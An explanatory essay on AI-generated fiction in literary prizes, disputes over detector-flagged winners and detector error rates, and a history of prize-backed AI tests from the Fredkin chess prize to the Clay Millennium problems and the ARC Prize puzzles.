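The Hoshi award's organizers announced on 30 November 2026 in Nikkei's *トピックス* (2026) that the award would end with its fourteenth edition, which had drawn 2,725 entries. They said the award had largely achieved its purpose, and didn't mention AI as a reason for ending it.

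### Drafts that the judges never see

A win shows that the judges preferred the text to the others they read. They can't tell from the text who wrote the sentences, how many drafts the entrant threw away or how heavily anyone edited the submitted one.

Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and one of them took an Excellence Award in 2022, becoming the first AI-assisted story to win a Hoshi prize. According to Yu, Ashizawa had written most of that story, with a little help from AI. The other hundred were mostly machine-generated, so the winner was the story that relied least on AI. Someone who heard only that an AI-assisted story had won might overestimate the machine's contribution.

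Submitting only the best of a model's stories can make the model seem a better writer than it is, even if nobody edits the text. If the quality of its stories follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or better than roughly 99 per cent of what the model writes. A judge who reads only that story will therefore greatly overrate the model. A win would still show that the model can occasionally write that well, but someone had to use an editor's skill to read the hundred stories and recognise the best one.

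In 2023 Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, came closer to leaving the writing to a machine. AI produced the title, prose, illustrations and pen name of "The Land of Machine Memories", which won second prize in a science-fiction contest in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. The organizers had invited Shen to enter and hid the experiment from the judges. But the story took 66 rounds of prompting, so a person was steering it throughout. The prize was also fairly easy to win, since Yu notes that eighteen stories shared second prize and about 90 of the roughly 200 entries won something.

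Two years earlier, a poetry collection generated with GPT-2 had beaten stronger competition to win an annual prize for the best original Slovak poetry book. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained the model on 2,108 Slovak works, selected and lightly edited its poems, and published them under the name Liza Gennart. GPT-2 is far weaker than today's models, so their selection of poems probably mattered a good deal.

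In 2025 a Japanese web novel won both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice in a fantasy contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis, and its author said generative AI had written a large majority of it. AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition and a manga adaptation, and changed its rules. The readers' vote is evidence that people enjoyed a mostly machine-written book, but it doesn't show how much of the AI's output the author discarded or corrected.

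When a model writes and a person selects, a prize doesn't show how much each contributed to the quality of the result. Human novelists also discard drafts, and most have editors, but in their case both the writing and the judgment that improved it come from people.

### Three disputed winners in 2026

In those cases the entrants or organizers acknowledged the AI. In three contests in 2026, readers alleged that a winner had used it secretly.

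The Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries. In May the magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago. The judges had praised its "precise yet richly evocative" language. According to Scroll.in, the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi thought parts of it were typical of ChatGPT. Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was very likely written by AI* reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, then ran the story through the detection program Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Pangram's makers then checked the prize's archive. Their *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* reports that the program flagged three of the five regional winners for 2026 and one of the five for 2025.

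Nazir could not be reached for comment that month, Good Morning America reported. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, responded on 19 May that every shortlisted writer had personally said they used no AI. In that statement, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, its director-general, Farook (2026), said the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust" until someone found a reliable way to detect AI. The entry rules required writers to confirm that the work was original and their own, but had no clause about AI, according to Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*.

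The foundation then spent a month interviewing the regional winners about how they worked and examining their notes, drafts and time-stamped documents. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". John Edward DeMicoli, the Maltese winner, who had also faced allegations, said in WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight* that he was satisfied with the review. On 30 June the foundation named Nazir the overall winner, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

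The foundation refused to use detectors, partly because doing so would mean handing over unpublished work without the writers' consent. This is a good reason not to screen thousands of entries, but it applies less well to five stories that *Granta* had already put online.

The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar allegation in October, days after Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won it with "The Blue Fighter". *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classified everything in the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI in a post on X. He wrote that the story drew on events in his own life, and he rejected the idea that a change in his style since his earlier work was suspicious (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, complained that the magazine had published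 before anyone could investigate properly (BBC, 2026, *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*).

The organizers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, they found that Kundizeza had made four Word documents before submitting, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He worked on the story from April to June 2025 and corresponded at length with the poet who inspired it. The review found "no evidence" of generative AI, and the award stands.

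Documents like these are more direct evidence of authorship than the finished story's style. They can't settle every doubt, because a time stamp shows when somebody edited a file but not where each sentence came from. But the correspondence with the poet predates the accusation by more than a year, so nobody could have written it as a defence.

The third dispute, over "Back and Forth" by Kavyta Kay, is unresolved. The story won a competition run by the British edition of *Harper's Bazaar*, and readers reported that the detector Pangram rated it 100 per cent AI-generated. UnHerd (2026) treated the score as proof and wrote that the judges had "fallen for AI content". In July, Harayda (2026) noted in *Letter from a Reader* that none of the six judges, who included the novelist Ruth Ozeki, appeared to have commented. Neither Kay nor the magazine seems to have answered the allegation publicly,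 so it rests on the detector's score and readers' impressions of the prose.

### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers validate a detector on texts whose origin they know. They collect human writing, preferably from before chatbots existed, and generate machine writing with a range of models. They train the detector on some of these texts, then count its mistakes on others that were not used in training. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags as machine-written, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of machine texts that it misses. Requiring stronger signs of AI before flagging a text lowers the first rate and raises the second.

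Pangram claims 99 per cent accuracy, according to Futurism's *It's a Lit Mag World*. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors are human texts wrongly flagged and how many are machine texts missed. In a test with equal numbers of each, a detector could score 99 per cent by catching every machine text but wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the human ones. It could get the same score by flagging no human text but missing 2 per cent of the machine ones, which would be much better for honest writers.

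Pangram cuts a text into segments, classifies each one and reports the share that it classifies as AI. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that it classified every segment as AI, not that it did so with complete confidence. The segments of one story usually share an author and a style, so a feature that causes an error in one segment may cause the same error in all of them.

Suppose that 2,000 honest writers enter a contest and the organizers run every story through a detector with an assumed false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It will flag about

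2,000 × 0.01 = 20

of them. Suppose that another 40 people break the rules by entering machine-written stories, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those, or 36. The organizers now have 56 flagged stories, and more than a third of them are by honest writers. If the false-positive rate were one in a thousand, they would have wrongly flagged only two people. The organizers therefore need to know the rate, and to know it for the kind of fiction they receive.

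The Commonwealth archive provides a rough check for false alarms. A Pangram researcher told Scroll.in that no winning story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. With five regional winners a year, 2012 to 2022 would supply 55 stories that were almost certainly written without a chatbot. No false alarms in 55 stories is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flagged one story in fifty would still flag none of them about a third of the time. The stories have also been online for years, and the test would be too easy if any of them were in the detector's training data.

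An average rate can also hide large differences between groups of writers. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and Kundizeza has said that AI is biased against African writers. Accusers may be checking some writers more than others, or detectors may make more mistakes with some varieties of English. Researchers could test the second possibility by running a detector on older stories from Zimbabwe or Trinidad and on older British and American fiction, then comparing how often it raises false alarms.

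Checking a few winners gives a detector far fewer chances for a false alarm than screening 2,000 entries. If all five Commonwealth winners were honest and the detector erred independently on one story in a hundred, it would flag three or more of them about once in 100,000 contests. Chance errors at that rate are therefore a poor explanation for Pangram's results. The program may be much less reliable on this kind of prose, or the judges may have favoured a style that it misclassifies as machine-written. The review might also have missed some use of AI. The foundation saw drafts and notes that the public hasn't, and a detector score doesn't prove that the foundation misread them.

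A clean result from Pangram does not prove that a person wrote a story, since the detector missed nearly all the passages from Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

### Prizes that ask how the work was made

Some organizers now ask entrants to document their process. In 2024 a contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara accepted stories by people, machines or both. *Creative Writing and AI*, by the head judge, Park, explains that every entrant had to describe in a separate file how they made the work, while the judges read the stories blind. The winner, Ruei-Jie Chang, had used ChatGPT for the story's initial idea and Claude to organize and translate a draft in Mandarin and English, which Chang then revised.

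The association that had invited Shen Yang opened a separate track for AI-assisted fiction in 2026. Yangtse Evening Post's *五十多篇AI辅助创作的科幻小说获奖了，它们是这样被评选出来的* (2026) reports that entrants had to submit an account of how they used AI, and that following the AI rules counted for 10 of the 100 marks. Fu Changyi, one of the organizers, said that no detector is completely reliable, so the contest depended on honest declarations. The first-prize winner worked out the plot, characters and emotions alone, then used AI to sift ideas for the setting and check the story's logic. Many weaker entries were generated with a single click and had hollow plots and flat characters.

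In France, the Prix Pascal opened for entries on 20 October 2026. The organizers invite fiction and non-fiction "co-written" with AI (Prix Pascal, 2026), though press reports describe it as a prize for machine-made novels. Entrants submit a manuscript of about 300,000 characters, a "seed" of about two pages outlining the idea, and a technical file naming the model and the prompts or agents they used. A jury of five judges the anonymous manuscripts on literary quality. The organizers don't present the prize as a test of machines. In their manifesto, on the same site, they say that AI's ability to write a text proves nothing and that they want to reward what an author achieves beyond it.

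Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026) called the prize's timing "problematic, to say the least". Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, makes a fuller case against the prize, calling it a "dispiriting provocation" at a time when writers are organising against machine-made novels. She finds it strange that entrants must now prove that a machine did the writing, and she objects that AI companies trained their models on books without the authors' consent. She describes someone typing a prompt into ChatGPT and winning a prize, but the organizers say they want more than that. Her objection about consent is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the winning book were excellent.

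The technical file would give researchers more information than most prizes do. They could run the same prompts through the same model many times and see how often the output came close to the winning manuscript. But the listed requirements don't include rejected drafts or a record of the author's edits, so researchers couldn't tell whether a large difference between the usual output and the winning manuscript came from selection or rewriting.

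## How long prize-backed tests have lasted

A literary prize goes to the best entry, so somebody wins nearly every year, but a prize for reaching a fixed result can stay unclaimed indefinitely, as Dartmouth's award for a passing sonnet did. A fair check of whether cash prizes get tests beaten quickly has to start from all the prizes announced, including those nobody collected, because people who think they do tend to have a few famous wins in mind.

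### Twelve prizes and two clocks

The table below includes a prize if it meets four conditions:

- A named sponsor publicly promised money.
- The sponsor fixed the result in advance, so the best entry would not get the money if it fell short.
- The result was a feat of reasoning, conversation, play or writing.
- AI systems have tried to reach the result, whether or not they succeeded.

The ARC Prize for solving visual puzzles also qualifies, but its organizers have replaced the test more than once, so it doesn't fit in a single row.

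The time a prize-backed test lasts can be measured from the sponsor's announcement until somebody achieves the feat, or until somebody meets all the prize's conditions and the sponsor pays. An "entrant" took part in the sponsor's competition, while an "outsider" achieved the feat, or something close to it, elsewhere.

| Prize | Announced | Threshold | Money | Feat achieved | Prize paid | Achieved by |
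|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin | 1980 | Beat the world chess champion in a match | $100,000 | 1997 | 1997 | Entrant |
| Ing | Mid-1980s | Beat a junior champion at Go | About $1.4 million | 2015 | No, expired in 2000 | Outsider |
| Loebner | 1990 | Pass for human in conversation, later with sound and pictures too | $100,000 | 2025, in text only | No, last contest in 2019 | Outsider |
| Clay, Riemann hypothesis | 2000 | Prove it | $1 million | 2026 | Not yet | No entry process |
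| Clay, Navier–Stokes | 2000 | Settle whether smooth flows can break down | $1 million | 2026 | Not yet | No entry process |
| Clay, four other problems | 2000 | Solve them | $1 million each | Not yet | No | Nobody |
| Winograd | 2014 | Answer 90 per cent of unseen pronoun questions | $25,000 | 2019, on published questions | No, offer withdrawn | Outsider |
| PoetiX | 2015 | Convince two of three judges | $5,000 at first | Never in the contest | No, last round in 2018 | Nobody |
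| AI Mathematical Olympiad | 2023 | Reach gold-medal standard with a publicly shared model in an approved contest | $5 million | 2025, by unreleased models | Not by November 2025 | Outsiders |

By November 2025, the sponsors had paid one of the twelve prizes. AI systems have achieved seven of the feats, if the looser versions in the table count, and the median wait for those seven was 26 years.

The Clay prizes are the most debatable entries in the table, because their sponsor meant them for mathematicians and not as tests of machines. If the table includes the two problems AI has solved, it must also include the four it hasn't. OpenAI had its model attempt all six open problems in September 2026, so listing only the successes would bias the table.

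### Seventeen years for chess

In 1980 Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered $100,000 for the first program to beat the reigning world chess champion. Carnegie Mellon University administered the prize. Fredkin also funded two smaller awards for progress toward that goal. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs won $5,000 in 1983, when their machine Belle reached the rating of a chess master. Later in the decade, Carnegie Mellon graduate students won $10,000 with Deep Thought, which had performed at roughly grandmaster level.

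IBM hired members of that group to build a successor, Deep Blue. It was a targeted system, with custom chips that helped it examine about 200 million chess positions a second. In February 1996 it won a game against the champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, and Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane collected Fredkin's prize money that July.

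The chess prize was awarded less than three months after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because anyone could check the result from the score. The prize committee still had to decide who counted as world champion. Kasparov had broken with the international chess federation in 1993, and in 1997 the federation recognised Anatoly Karpov as champion. The committee accepted Kasparov, whom most people considered the stronger player.

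The Fredkin Prize is the only prize in the table that worked as its sponsor intended, and it took seventeen years. It's hard to say how much Fredkin's money contributed, since IBM offered $700,000 to the winner of the rematch.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, offered $100,000 in 1990 for the first program to pass a version of Turing's test. He also paid a much smaller sum at each contest for the most humanlike program, so the Loebner Prize had a winner almost every year even though no program passed the test.

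At the first contest, in Boston in 1991, each program discussed a single topic of its maker's choice, and the organizers asked the judges to talk naturally and not to try to trip up the programs. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won with the topic "whimsical conversation," which excused replies that made no sense. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person. Some judges took a human participant for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

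In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design ruled out any useful outcome, and that a prize for passing was premature. Turing's examiner could change the subject from a summer's day to Mr Pickwick, and Shieber saw that a contest that forbids such changes no longer tests what Turing wanted to test; it mostly rewards whoever best hides a program's limits.

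Shieber illustrated his argument about timing with flight. If someone in Leonardo da Vinci's day had offered a yearly prize for staying in the air longest, the winners would have strapped springs to their feet, and the springs would have improved each year without leading to a wing. Shieber preferred the prize that the industrialist Henry Kremer offered in 1959 for human-powered flight, because its goal was only a little beyond what engineers could already do. Even so, no one won it until 1977. For AI, Shieber suggested an occasional award for a real advance.

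Loebner dropped the restriction on topics in 1995. Under the later rules, a program that passed in text alone would earn $25,000, and one that also handled sound and images would earn the full $100,000. Loebner died in 2016, and the contest ended in 2019 without anyone having won either sum.

Six years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In each game an interrogator held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes said which was the person. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of its games. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

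GPT-4.5 got that score only when the researchers told it to play a rather introverted young person who uses slang. Without those instructions it scored 36 per cent. Turing would hardly have minded, since his game is about pretending, but the score measures the model and the prompt together.

The result clearly beats Turing's 70 per cent forecast, but it would not have won Loebner's $100,000 because the conversations contained no sound or pictures. The text-only award is a closer match, though judges in several of the later Loebner contests had more than twenty minutes with each program. The contest had already ended by the time of this result. The test was therefore passed about 35 years after the prize was set up, at least for short typed conversations, but the prize will probably never be awarded.

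### Winograd schemas

The Winograd Schema Challenge was an attempt to avoid the Loebner Prize's problems by replacing conversation with short questions that have definite answers. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2011 and developed it with Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis, who later wrote the critique of ChatGPT's poems. Its name comes from an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd:

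- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

The program has to say who "they" are. Changing one word changes the answer from the councilmen to the demonstrators, although the grammar stays the same. The designers hoped a program would need some knowledge of councils and protests to get both versions right, and they tried to avoid questions it could answer by counting which words often occur together.

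In 2014 the software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program that came close to human accuracy, with a threshold of 90 per cent. The only contest took place in New York in July 2016. Its first round had 60 questions about pronouns in ordinary prose, and programs that passed would go on to a second round of true Winograd schemas. The best program answered 58 per cent correctly. Guessing would have got about 45 per cent, since some questions had more than two possible answers. So the winner of the round got 35 right where a guesser would expect 27, and the standard deviation for guessing is

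√(60 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 3.9

A lead of eight is about two standard deviations, and it was the best result among several entries, so the program that achieved it may not have been much better than chance. No entry reached the second round. The organizers cancelled a contest planned for 2018, and Nuance withdrew the prize money.

Language models passed the threshold a year later. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI collected about 44,000 similar problems from online workers and fine-tuned a language model on them. The model then correctly answered 90.1 per cent of a standard set of 273 Winograd schemas. Yejin Choi, one of the researchers, had been on the team that won Dartmouth's sonnet contest in 2016.

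*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), co-written by Levesque's colleagues Davis and Morgenstern, accepts that models had beaten the test but denies that this gave machines common sense. Dating the defeat to 2019 is slightly generous to the models, because the 273 schemas had been online for years and the contest would have used new ones. Five years is still a short time for the test to have lasted, but the prize money can't have attracted the winners, since the sponsor had already left.

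### Olympiad gold without the Olympiad prize

The quickest feat in the table took twenty months. In November 2023 XTX Markets, a London trading firm, announced the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a $10 million fund named after the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. Half was for the first AI model to perform at IMO gold-medal standard, and the rest was for progress prizes.

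At the IMO itself, contestants write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together solved four problems, enough for a silver medal. Skuse writes in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that the systems didn't work under contest conditions, because people first had to translate the problems into a formal language and some solutions took days. A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems in ordinary language within the time limits. In July 2026 an AI achieved a perfect score, according to LRT's *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026).

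None of the 2025 gold-level results could win the $5 million. XTX Markets requires that a model be shared publicly by its makers and enter a competition approved by the prize's organizers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did neither. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone can download, and reported a gold-level score on that summer's problems. The model met the first requirement but not the second, and the problems had by then been public for four months.

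The prize's own contests set a different kind of test, with 50 problems whose whole-number answers a computer can mark, and entrants have to run open models on limited hardware. The winners solved 29 problems in 2024 and 34 in 2025. The $5 million was still on offer in November 2025, when the organizers opened a third round.

The 2025 medals are not an example of a prize being won in under two years, because the sponsor wanted gold-level ability in a model that everybody could use. The companies that reached that level first had no reason to give their models away for a sum that is small by their standards.

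### What Clay's rules still require

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its Millennium Prizes in Paris on 24 May 2000, with $1 million for each of seven problems and no time limit. The best known was the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which Bernhard Riemann extended in 1859 to almost all complex numbers, those of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that at every other zero a = ½. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out.

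In May, Howlett (2026) wrote in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* that "hardly anyone is trying to solve" the problem, despite its million-dollar prize. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

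The mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, needed about a day to confirm the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. The maintainers made sure that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly and that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code compile. They then compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. The first test had lasted twenty-six and a half years.

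The second has some way to go. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out a procedure that its board approved in 2018:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has to publish the solution. Clay can relax the requirements for the publication if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.
2. At least two years have to pass after publication.
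3. The solution has to gain general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. Clay decides whether it has, and may consider later papers, conferences and awards.
4. Clay then decides whether the case deserves detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field, and makes its decision after they report.

Even if Clay treated the release of the code as publication, which it has not said it will do, the two years would run until 20 November 2028. Counting from the publication of a journal article would make the date later. Clay can also change its rules at any time, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, gives no sign that it will shorten the process. The institute accepted that computers and formal verification were much less advanced when it devised the rules, but said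 that their principles remain valid and that the "unhurried nature" of the process is still valuable.

General acceptance may take longest. The rules don't mention human understanding, but in the December statement the institute said that acceptance "flows from understanding", and mathematicians don't yet understand this proof. Alpöge published only code, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Torres also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years. Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide within two days, with the help of three AI systems, but it only reduces the argument's main inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright.

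Under its rules, Clay can give a prize to one person or divide it among several, and nearly "any person" may be eligible apart from Clay's own insiders. The rules don't cover a share for software or for the company that owns it. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said in a podcast that the institute had not decided who deserves the credit, and Alpöge has not said whether he wants the money, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026). If Clay can't settle the attribution, it may award no prize.

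The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which it doesn't, and that Lean had checked the proof (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Clay accepts either a proof or a disproof for this problem. Three days later, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the institute's process as "deliberately unhurried".

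OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. It spent millions of dollars on computing for this proof, more than the prize is worth, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for nearly a year, and said OpenAI began only after hearing about their work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its public release. Clay's rules partly address this problem. The institute must look closely at whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and may include the people behind them in the award.

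Long waits between a proof and its prize were normal at Clay before AI arrived. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the seven problems, in 2002 and 2003. Clay awarded him the prize in 2010, and he turned it down. The prize lasted under three years if measured from its announcement to Perelman's first posting, which makes it one of the fastest ever won, and ten years if measured to the award.

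### The prizes people forget

Anyone who estimates how long prizes last from the ones they remember will get too short an answer. Prizes that are won get a ceremony and a place in histories of the field, but sponsors usually let unwon prizes lapse, often without an announcement.

Suppose that sponsors announced ten prizes on the same day twenty years ago. Entrants won five of them after one, two, three, four and five years, and the other five are still open. The average for the prizes with winners is three years. But if somebody won all five of the others today, the average for the whole group would be

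(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 × 20) ÷ 10 = 11.5 years

and it grows for every year that they stay open.

The Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki backed the Ing Prize, which offered about $1.4 million for a program that could beat a junior champion at Go, many times what Fredkin had promised for chess. The offer expired in 2000, when the best programs were still losing to good amateurs. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, about thirty years after the prize was announced and fifteen years after it expired. Far more people remember AlphaGo than the prize, although the prize is better evidence of how little a large reward could do for computer Go in the 1990s. The table probably omits other lapsed offers because few people remember them.

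A list of recent wins is also misleading, because it will always show short waits, however many prizes from the same years are still open. If a sponsor announced a prize in 2023 and somebody has already won it, the wait was three years at most.

The claim holds up better outside conversation, games and mathematics. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10 per cent improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations, and it paid in 2009. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a driverless desert race in which no vehicle got further than about seven miles. When it repeated the race in October 2005, five vehicles finished and Stanford University's won $2 million. Both sponsors had picked goals only slightly beyond the reach of existing methods, as Shieber recommended, and both paid entrants who had worked specifically towards those goals.

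The dates of the feats in the table seem to have depended very little on when the prizes were announced. Four of the seven feats came within twenty months, between the Turing test result in March 2025 and the Riemann proof in November 2026, though their sponsors had announced the prizes in 1990, 2000, 2000 and 2023. An estimate of how long a prize-backed test lasts would be two years if based only on the Olympiad and thirty-five if based only on the Loebner Prize, even though those two feats were four months apart.

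## The ARC Prize and its puzzles

The ARC Prize offers money for programs that solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. Its organizers try to write puzzles that people find easy and that nobody can prepare for, and they have released two new sets as AI systems caught up. In December 2026 they awarded the grand prize for the second set, about twenty months after releasing it. A general-purpose model scored 99.95 per cent on the third set just over five months after its release. The $700,000 grand prize for the third set is still unclaimed, because such models can't enter the contest and the eligible programs haven't done as well.

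### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first puzzles in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a system can get that skill from enormous practice or from knowledge its makers built in. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

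Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game, and one plays well after ten hands and the other after ten thousand. They would then do equally well in a tournament, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes all three sets of puzzles, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Sonnets are little use for measuring this ability because language models have already trained on so many.

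To compare learners fairly, a tester needs a task that gives none of them a head start. Chollet's puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people have from early childhood, such as knowing that objects hold together and that one shape can be inside another. The puzzles don't require language or general knowledge.

### One puzzle, step by step

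Each puzzle in the first two sets shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 cells on a side and ten possible colours. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the colours as numbers. In this small invented puzzle, 0 stands for black:

```
Example 1
6 0 0 0         0 0 0 0
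0 0 3 3   -->   0 0 6 6
0 0 3 0         0 0 6 0
0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0

Example 2
0 4 0 0         0 2 0 0
4 4 4 0   -->   2 2 2 0
0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0
0 0 0 2         0 0 0 0

Test
0 0 5 0
1 0 5 5   -->   ?
0 0 0 5
0 0 0 0
```

In the first example a magenta cell (6) disappears and a green shape (3) turns magenta. "Turn green into magenta" would explain that, but the second example contains no green. "Use the colour in the top left corner" fails as well, since that corner is black in the second example. A rule that fits both is that the shape takes the colour of the lone cell, which then vanishes. In the test grid the grey shape (5) should therefore turn blue (1):

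```
0 0 1 0
0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0
```

People solve this quickly because they see a large object and a small one. A program that starts from sixteen numbers has to find that description among many others. The rule also doesn't help with the next puzzle, which might be about symmetry.

The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of handwritten operations until one turned every example input into the right output. Such a search soon becomes unmanageable as programs get longer. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 possible two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs.

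### The contest and its rules

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 and offered more than $1 million in prizes, including a grand prize for solving 85 per cent of the hidden puzzles. The best entry that year scored 53.5 per cent. It used *test-time training*, in which a program trains its model a little further on a puzzle's examples before answering it.

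Contestants in the ARC Prize can't use the strongest models, so the contest doesn't show what the best available AI can do. Their programs run on the competition site Kaggle without internet access, which prevents them from passing the puzzles on to GPT or Claude. Kaggle also limits hardware and running time. Entrants have to publish their own code under a permissive licence before they learn their official score, and any outside code they use must be open-source too. These rules keep the hidden puzzles secret and let everyone build on the winning methods.

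The foundation tests commercial models separately on another hidden set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. General-purpose models had taken the previous four years to get from 0 to 5 per cent. The higher score exceeded the prize's 85 per cent threshold, but o3 wasn't eligible to win.

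In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles look like the original ones but combine several rules, or use a shape as a symbol that the solver must interpret. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. The foundation tested them on more than 400 people without training, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten of them attempted each puzzle.

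NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won that year's contest with 24 per cent, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. Commercial systems scored higher but cost more. According to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle, and a solver that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 per cent at about $30 a puzzle. Poetiq's solver has a model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, fixes the errors and combines several attempts. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq agreed with a critic that the solver is specialised, but said it had built the solver using a more general system.

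A year later the best contest score had almost quadrupled. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, solved 91.25 per cent of the hidden puzzles. Four teams passed 85 per cent and shared a $150,000 bonus. Chen earned about $450,000 in all, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the award the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

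Because 2026 was the last year for these puzzles, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised the grand prize to the top team, whatever its score. Chen also beat the original threshold by six points, so he would have won under the old rule too. By then the contestants were only months behind the commercial models. GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 per cent in July, and contestants submitted their final entries at the beginning of November.

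### Practising on lookalikes

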